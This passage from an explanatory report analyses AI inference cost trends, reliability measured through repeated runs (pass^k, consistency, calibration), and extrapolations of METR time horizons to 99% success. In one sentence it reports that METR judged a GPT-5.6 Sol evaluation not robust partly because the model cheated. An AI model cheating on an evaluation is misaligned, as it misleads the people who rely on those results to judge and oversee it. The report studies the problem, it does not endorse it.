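| Emberson and Roodman | lowest cost of reaching a score | 13-fold fall |
| Zhu | posted price per token at equal capability | 1.7-fold fall |

These rates differ partly because they were measured at different levels of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of capability, the price per token fell 1.6-fold a year at the lower level and 2.3-fold at the higher one. Zhu's index also leaves out any savings from shorter reasoning, which accounted for all of the saving in the FrontierMath example.

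All of the series match models by average score, so none of them holds reliability fixed. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models, which account for some of the savings, seem to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model may therefore fail more often in everyday use than an older one with the same score.

### The best result gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite trend when they followed the record-holder on each test. The cost of running it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though this range is rough because each test had only about five to seven record-holders. They explain the rise with an example in which inference gets ten times cheaper but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much. They also cite a cost of about $3,000 per task for o3 at a high setting on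 the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost cut the yearly improvement roughly in half among the models that offered the best value, but made no difference for the seven record-holders alone. The adjustment also mattered much less on the AIME-style test and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may have improved models on these two tests without directly raising the cost of inference. This does not fit easily with Ord's argument that RL helps mainly by letting models make use of longer outputs.

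More recent figures show how steep the last step can be. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and prices models, published these results for models at their maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | about $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | about $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 60 | about $3 |

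Sol scored eight points higher than Luna at five times the cost, and Fable 5 scored one point higher than Sol at three times Sol's cost. Sol and Fable 5 come from different companies, so part of the price difference between them may be a difference in profit margins. The index combines many tests, so its points can't be used as a success rate to calculate the cost per successful task. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

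A mid-priced model such as Terra can be a poor deal. *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Sol or Luna could match or beat Terra at every effort level for the same cost or less. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by only 20%.

Ord bases his case for rising costs on frontier models, comparing what successive ones cost to run on METR's software tasks as their time horizons grew. Epoch AI objects that all of these models were state of the art at release, so the comparison can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. In its example, replicating the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. Two years later, the same job would cost $500 if costs fall tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold.

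Both accept that users pay for RL's long outputs every time and that the first users of a new ability may pay a lot. They disagree about how long this lasts. Epoch AI expects the high cost of any given task to be temporary, though it thinks the fall in costs may slow, because very small models may never be capable agents however well a developer distils them. Someone who always needs the newest ability keeps paying high prices, because they move to a more expensive model each time the old one gets cheap.

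A frontier agent can run up a large bill and still be cheap compared with a human doing the same work. Redwood Research estimated time horizons that count only successes costing less than a set fraction of the human cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. The models passed long tasks less often than short ones, but their successes on long tasks were more likely to fall under the cap.

### Buying reliability with repeated attempts

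Users who need a better success rate than one attempt offers can pay for several. If five attempts are independent, each is right 70% of the time, and the wrong ones all give the same answer, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct attempts. Reaching 99% this way takes 31 attempts. A checker that recognises correct answers is far more effective, because one correct attempt is enough.

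| Success rate of one attempt | Majority of five | Up to five attempts with a perfect checker | Average attempts used with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.999% | 1.1 |

With a checker, the user can stop at the first correct answer, so a solver that is right 70% of the time needs 1.4 attempts on average. Voting always takes five attempts and is less reliable.

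Voting makes the 40% solver worse, which matters because real tests mix easy and hard problems. Suppose a model solves half of its problems every time and the other half 40% of the time, and that its wrong attempts at a problem all give the same answer. Its average score is 70% with a single attempt per problem, but falls to about 66% with five votes and to 50% with very many. If the wrong answers differ, voting does better, since the correct answer can win without a majority.

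The measured gains from voting are consistent with attempts sharing errors. Voting raised R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 77.9% to 86.7%, but three votes would have given 87.5% if every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent. By contrast, OpenAI's o1 needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach its gold-medal programming score, and the contest's own tests checked them. With only 50 submissions, o1 evidently failed to select some of the good solutions it had generated.

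Many tasks have no such checker, and voting often can't replace it. Two correct changes to a program may differ in every line, so a user can't simply count identical answers. An agent that has already sent a refund can't take five more attempts and keep the best. Where a checker does exist, its mistakes limit the result. If users keep sampling until an answer passes, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

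p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.7 and f = 10%, this is about 96%, however many attempts the user buys. Reaching 99% requires a checker that accepts fewer than about 2.4% of wrong answers. Both figures assume the checker's errors are independent of the solver's. A checker that is a similar model may accept the mistakes the solver makes most often.

Longer thinking can work better than repetition. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports that agents asked to fix a fault in the astronomy library Astropy, given the original description, succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With a perfect checker, repeating low-effort attempts until one succeeded would take about two attempts on average, so high effort would be cheaper only if it cost less than 2.1 times as much per attempt (0.99 / 0.47). Without a checker, the user has little choice but to pay for the extra thinking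 or improve the instructions. Across ten more-structured descriptions of the same task, the agents succeeded 99.6% of the time.

This was the most extreme case among five tasks. On three of the others, the agents succeeded almost every time at any setting. The fifth, from the web framework Django, left room for improvement under every description. Repetition, longer thinking and better instructions can make a model more reliable on some tasks, but their effect on one task is a poor predictor of their effect on another.

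### Why prices say little about costs

A price includes a profit margin or a subsidy, and outsiders usually can't tell which. OpenAI said the July cuts passed on savings from running its models more efficiently, partly through improvements that GPT-5.6 had helped to make. Stronger competition could also have led to the cuts. General improvements to the serving software would probably have helped Luna and Terra similarly, so the gap between their 80% and 20% cuts suggests that OpenAI was also choosing where to compete.

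Gundlach and colleagues use open models to estimate how much profit margins have shrunk. Anyone can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among open models and 5.3-fold among all models, so shrinking margins can explain little of the decline. On the AIME-style test, the cost fell 4.7-fold and 11.7-fold, a 2.5-fold difference that shrinking margins could explain. But the intervals are wide, and closed laboratories may instead have made more technical progress. Dividing the open-model trend by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, about 1.4-fold, leaves a gain of roughly threefold a year from better models and software.

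List prices also differ from what customers pay. Zhu notes that caching, batch processing and enterprise agreements can lower the bill, and that the public record doesn't show whether these discounts have grown. If they have, the prices customers pay have fallen faster than the index.

As with Cursor's fast versions, prices are a poor guide to model size. After the July cut, Luna's token prices were 12.5 times lower than GPT-5.4's in March, according to figures from Tom's Hardware, but the cut alone had made Luna five times cheaper overnight. Prices are also a poor guide to training costs, which rose about 3.5-fold a year at the frontier from 2020, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Hindustan Times, while the price of any given level of ability fell.

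The cost of an attempt gives a rough idea of what RL might cost, because RL consists largely of attempts. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the costs of testing and RL probably rise together. At Sol's $1.04 per task, the 5.3 million attempts DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would cost about $5.5 million. But a laboratory pays its own costs rather than the list price, and its training tasks may be much longer or shorter than those in the index.

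## Repeated-run tests of reliability

Anyone with access to a model can measure its reliability by giving it the same task several times and counting the successes, without knowing how the developer trained the model. This is still uncommon, because benchmark results usually come from one attempt at each of many tasks, or from several attempts averaged into a single number.

### What an average of 90% can mean

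Two hypothetical models could both average a 90% success rate if one succeeded 90% of the time on every task, while the other always succeeded on 90% of the tasks and always failed the rest.

| | Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks with one success and one failure in two attempts | 18% | 0% |

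If a model succeeds 90% of the time on every task, each failure is bad luck and another attempt will probably work. With a perfect checker, a single retry raises the success rate to 99%. If a second model always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying the failures wastes money. The user should identify those tasks and give them to a person, and the developer has to add something the model lacks, such as new training data or a missing tool. RL that only compares attempts at the same task can't help this second model, because all its attempts at a given task get the same result.

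Both models would have the same published average, however many attempts went into it. Two attempts per task would be enough to tell them apart, since the first model's results would differ on 18% of tasks and the second model's on none. Variation in the total score would also help distinguish them. On a test of 100 tasks, the first model's score would typically move by about three points from one run to the next (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03), while the second model's would never change.

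### Agents that operate a computer

Real agents fall between these extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several on OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model works on a computer desktop by clicking and typing. They ran each task n times, counted the c runs that succeeded, and estimated pass^k as

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

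where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If 9 of 10 runs succeed, for example, the estimate for three successes in a row is 84/120, or 0.70.

In ten runs per task, GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It therefore never solved about 22% and solved the remaining 42% in some runs but not others. The main experiments used three runs per task. The last column below is the average cubed, which is what pass^3 would be if all tasks were equally hard.

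| Model | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

The measured values are far above the last column, so much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then looked for the causes of the inconsistency. An obvious candidate was the randomness with which a model picks its next token, so they removed it from three small open models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. Since token selection was no longer random, the remaining differences presumably began on the desktop, where small changes in timing or appearance can lead an agent to act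 differently. Cosmetic changes to the desktop also lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by less, and Kimi's barely changed.

Unclear instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the grading script would check, without giving away the solution. This raised pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. Some of the original failures therefore came from reasonable interpretations of a vague request that didn't match the grading script, where a person would have asked for clarification. When a simulated user with access to the grading signals explained what had gone wrong and allowed up to five retries, pass^3 rose to 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. Telling the models only that an attempt had failed helped less (55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%). Few real users could give feedback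 as precise as the simulated user's explanations, so the results with those explanations are optimistic.

The third cause was that agents chose different plans on different runs. To test this, the researchers started from the clarified instructions, extracted a plan from earlier runs of the same task, and refined it once more after further runs. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's dropped from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan, then recovered to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude prefers to solve tasks by writing code, whose effects their software often missed when it reviewed the runs. The method also needs correct labels for the earlier runs. It may suit a company that repeats the same job every day, but it reveals little about a job an agent is seeing for the first time.

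### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divides reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | compares repeated runs of the same task |
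| Robustness | tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | success rate under the change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | compares the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | rule violations and their severity | share of runs without a violation, and average severity of the violations |

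The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), so it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not their successors. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and file handling, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because they had known errors. The protocol calls for five runs of every task, with the model's randomness switched off where the company allows it.

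The outcome measure takes p, the share of runs of a task that succeed, and averages this over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The measure separates the two invented models well: the one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score 0.64, and the other would score 1. But because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.76 even though it solves only 20.5% of its airline attempts.

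To test robustness to rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The score is the success rate on the reworded tasks divided by the rate on the originals. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 because its success rate fell from 60.3% to about 53%, while GPT-5.5's rate did not fall. On GAIA, several models did markedly worse on the reworded questions, probably because a slightly different reading can start a completely different web search, whereas an airline agent has few valid actions. Because the score compares averages, it can miss changes on individual tasks. If rewording breaks three tasks and fixes three others, the ratio stays at 1.

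Nearly all models score close to 1 on tool faults, but the test is milder than a 20% failure rate would be. The researchers' code makes a tool call fail with probability 0.2, then automatically retries it up to three times, with recovery probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the code ran as published, an agent saw an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

To score safety, GPT-4o checks the record of each run for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. GPT-5.5 had no violations in 93.6% of its airline runs, and the violations in the rest had an average severity of 0.6 out of 1, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score is itself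 an average, though, so an agent that did something catastrophic in one run out of a hundred would still get 0.99.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid progress in accuracy. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same group maintains, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

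How reliable a model appears depends heavily on how reliability is defined. Princeton publishes separate results for each model on the 26 airline tasks, including *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The first two rows of this table are published figures, and the other three can be worked out from them.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
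|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks always solved | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks sometimes solved | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never solved | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

The success rates match whole numbers of successes out of 78 (62/78 is 79.5%) but not out of 130, so these results probably come from three runs of the 26 tasks, not five. With three runs, a task with mixed results has p = 1/3 or 2/3. Its consistency is 1/9 in both cases, which lowers the sum across tasks by 8/9. Five such tasks give 1 − (5 × 8/9) / 26 = 0.829, which is GPT-5.5's score. With 62 successes in total, it must then have solved 18 or 19 tasks in every run.

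Outcome consistency barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but pass^3 rose from just under 50% to about 70%. Most of the gain came from tasks that GPT-5.2 never solved and GPT-5.5 always solves, while the number of unpredictable tasks fell only from six to five. The higher pass^3 is a big improvement for someone who needs a job done correctly every time. Rabanser and colleagues chose measures that are independent of accuracy, to describe the pattern of failures rather than their number. That choice is legitimate, but their headline result doesn't mean that pass^k has stagnated.

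Their overall score also has little room to rise, because it averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models already score near the top on robustness. The robustness score divides a model's performance under changed conditions by its normal success rate, so even Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.98.

The original formula for outcome consistency mistakenly set every task with mixed results to zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, an essay on the first version. Because of the mistake, these figures actually show the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, which is still useful to know. For GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a share of 0.538, or 14 of 26 tasks, and an average success rate of 67.7% (88 of 130 runs). The other 12 tasks had mixed results. These totals imply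 that the model solved between 8 and 14 tasks on all five runs, so its pass^5 is between 31% and 54%.

Inconsistency remains a larger problem on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that agents behave more predictably when they have a small set of tools and a structured task.

### Can a model know when it has failed?

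An agent that fails one time in ten could still be dependable if it reliably flagged which results to distrust. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each one to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap between average confidence and actual success across groups of runs with similar confidence. GPT-5.2 scores 0.728 on the airline tasks, an average gap of 27 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.890, a gap of 11. Recent models are generally better calibrated, especially Claude models. Errors in a test distort this measure, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort scores 0.810 on the 26 corrected tasks but 0.676 on all 50, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2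 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*.

An agent that reports 90% confidence after every run and succeeds 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the failures. The ability to separate successes from failures is called discrimination. The researchers measure it by pairing every successful run with every failed one and calculating how often the successful run has the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.2 scores 0.567 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.720. On GAIA, discrimination hasn't noticeably improved across generations and has got worse in some of the newest models.

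A score of 0.72 is too low to make GPT-5.5 a 99% reliable agent on the airline tasks. Suppose a user wants 99% of accepted results to be correct and is willing to reject a fifth of the good ones. Of GPT-5.5's 62 successes and 16 failures, the user would accept about 50 successes and could accept only half a failure. The confidence scores would have to catch about 97% of the failures. They would then put at least 0.8 × 0.97, or 78%, of the success-failure pairs in the right order, but GPT-5.5's scores do this for only 72%. Even if the scores were good enough, someone else would have to redo more than a third of the work.

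The top-ranked agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has a more encouraging result, scoring 0.97 for calibration and 0.80 for discrimination, with 68.5% accuracy. By the same calculation, it would need a discrimination score of at least 0.79, so it just clears the minimum. But an agent can rank 80% of the pairs correctly and still miss many more failures than the user could accept.

Self-assessment at the end of a task also comes too late if the agent has already sent a refund by mistake. To prevent the mistake, the agent would have to predict it. It could in principle learn to recognise tasks that it always fails. But if it fails every task one time in ten at random, it can't tell from the task whether it will fail, and it would have to notice the mistake as it happens.

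Rabanser and colleagues think an agent doing high-stakes work without human review would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stopped mattering whether its failures were predictable. Below that level, a well-placed warning reduces the harm from failures but doesn't make the agent succeed more often.

### Why the trend has no single cause

Repeated runs can show that a newer model succeeds on every attempt at more tasks than an older one, but not whether the developer achieved this with more RL, a larger model or better data, because all of these usually change between releases. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. But the companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so "smaller" refers to the cheaper products in a range. The researchers also suspect that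 developers deliberately trained recent models to be better calibrated, but say they can't confirm it.

The harness is easier to study, because outsiders control it. Rabanser and colleagues used the same harness for all models on each benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer, but another harness could change both the scores and the ranking. In the OSWorld experiments, GPT-5 ran in a harness called Agent S3 and Claude in the benchmark's own setup, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to the models alone. Instructions matter about as much. With clarified instructions, GPT-5's pass^3 was 57.6%, close to the 61.2% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached with the original instructions.

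Outsiders can also change how long a model thinks. On the 26 airline tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time without extended reasoning and 67.7% at its highest effort. With only 26 tasks, that gain could be partly chance. The model also became much better at recognising its failures, with its discrimination score rising from 0.567 to 0.747. This comparison is as close as the published results come to isolating a cause, but it concerns how much inference compute people give a model after training.

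## Extrapolating to 99% success and beyond

Repeated runs show how reliable a model is today. To forecast when models will do day-long jobs with 99% success, most outsiders extend the trend in METR's time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR fits a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The suite it used through the first half of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a human from a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks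 and relied on an expert's estimate for those. The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a script marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR then fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

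horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If the slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. If β is 0.6, the fractions are about 1/10 and 1/2,100. So for a given 50% horizon, lowering β from 1 to 0.6 shortens the 80% horizon 2.5-fold and the 99% horizon 21-fold.

In a separate note, METR (2026) warns that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work independently. A 50% horizon of two hours is also an average across tasks, so it doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 99% horizon would also be an average across tasks.

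### The latest values

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, so figures from before and after aren't directly comparable.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | old suite, before the correction |
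| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | old suite, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | current suite, after the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | current suite, after the correction |

The 80% value for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's noise-adjusted estimate. The value for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and may be somewhat high. METR calls 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. The uncertainty is large even below that, and METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

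The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the 80% horizon had grown at the same pace. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old suite. Both figures are probably slightly too short, because they predate the correction, which lowered the newest models' horizons most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is reasonable for recent models, though it wrongly attributes the figure to the original plot.

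The series on this suite ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't consider the result robust, partly because the model cheated. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, it found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

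### A constant chance of failure

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, so outsiders have to assume how success changes on short tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest assumption, a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Success then falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

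S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that succeeds on half of day-long tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-day tasks. We would expect this if a long task were a chain of subtasks, failing any one subtask could fail the whole task, and the agent seldom recovered from a mistake.

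The formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of T50, the 99% horizon at 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon at 1/693. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to the measured 15 minutes.

Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his formula.) This may be because humans are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord notes that averaging people of different ability could also produce the slower decline, because the few who succeed on long tasks are mostly the strongest.

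In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate for AI agents too. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution to METR's data. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate formula. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Newer models failed less often at every stage, but k hardly changed.

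For a given 50% horizon, a model that does better than the constant-rate formula on long tasks does worse on short ones, so its 99% horizon is shorter. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under the constant-rate formula.

A k below 1 also doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes. If each task had its own constant failure rate, and some tasks were harder per minute than others, the average success rate across tasks would still fall more slowly than the constant-rate formula predicts, as it would for a mixture of strong and weak humans.

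### Working out the 99% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the choice of curve matters. On METR's old task suite, its time horizons were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The other figures here are calculated from those two values and an assumed doubling time of four months.

With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 289 × 0.322, or 93 minutes, which is more than three times the measured value. The 99% horizon would be 289 / 69, or 4.2 minutes.

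METR's logistic curve can pass through both measured points. Their ratio, 289 / 27 = 10.7, has to equal 4^(1/β), so β is about 0.585. The 99% horizon is then 289 minutes divided by 99^(1/0.585), which is about 2,600, giving roughly 7 seconds. A Weibull curve through the same points has a k of about 0.48 and gives a 99% horizon of 2.5 seconds.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Months by which the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon |
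|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 min | 4.2 min | 25 s | 24 |
| Logistic | 27 min (fitted) | 7 s | 0.1 s | 45 |
| Weibull | 27 min (fitted) | 2.5 s | 0.02 s | 51 |

The last column shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach 289 minutes if the curve kept its shape and all horizons doubled every four months. On the constant-rate curve, the 99% horizon would have to grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings, or two years. On the logistic curve, it would take 11.3 doublings, or nearly four years. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so models would do tasks of nearly five hours with 99% success by late 2027 on the constant-rate curve and by the summer of 2029 on the logistic curve. If the doubling time went back to seven months, reaching that point would take about three and a half years on the constant-rate curve and six and a half years on the logistic curve.

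The 99.9% horizons on the two fitted curves are shorter than any task in METR's suite, so they are better read as a prediction that Opus 4.5 would fail more than one in a thousand tasks at every length METR tests.

The starting values are also uncertain. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, a self-published book, reports a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the model's 50% horizon, an elevenfold range. An error in the 50% value alone would change the slope of the fitted curve and could move the 99% horizon by a much larger factor.

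### Why METR's data can't settle the shape of the curve

The constant-rate curve is the easiest to test. It predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail about 0.2% of one-minute tasks, while the logistic curve predicts 3.5% and the Weibull curve predicts 4.5%. In 300 such tasks, which is more than the 228 METR has across all lengths, the constant-rate curve predicts about one failure, the logistic about ten, and the Weibull 13 to 14. Even 300 tasks couldn't reliably distinguish the logistic curve from the Weibull, because either count could easily vary by three or more by chance.

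Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted the full data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. The difference is smaller in the Opus 4.5 table because both curves must pass through the same 80% point. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

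METR's own comparison supports him. It fitted several alternative curves to Opus 4.6's results and checked how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Readers can also use its tables to calculate the 99% horizon that each curve implies.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a separate slope for each model | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 s |
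| Logistic, with one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 s |

The curve with one slope for all models made the best predictions, though METR found several others did about as well. The three 50% horizons differ by less than half, but the longest 99% horizon is 16 times the shortest.

The slope of the logistic curve depends heavily on a few surprising failures. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had only improved. The curve assigns a very low probability to failures on very easy tasks, so when some occur, the whole fitted curve flattens. Such failures could come from the model or from a broken task, and a few broken tasks this easy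 could determine the 99% horizon.

METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, because a model may always have some small chance of failing. It took the figure from research on human reliability that suggests people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This curve fitted about as well as the standard one. Under it, there is no 99.9% horizon, because even the shortest tasks can't reach that success rate.

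Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem with extending a straight line. When they let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs, they found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent with an 80% success rate on 30-minute tasks may therefore do little better on 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one would also take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted left-out tasks better than METR's on all 12 of their measures, which include the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons but not of a 99% horizon.

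### How many successes it takes to show 99%

A direct test avoids the choice of curve, because it simply counts failures on tasks of the required length. If a model fails with probability f on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for f gives

f ≈ 3 / n

This is the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after n attempts without a failure. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded.

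| Success rate to establish | Attempts needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 |
| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

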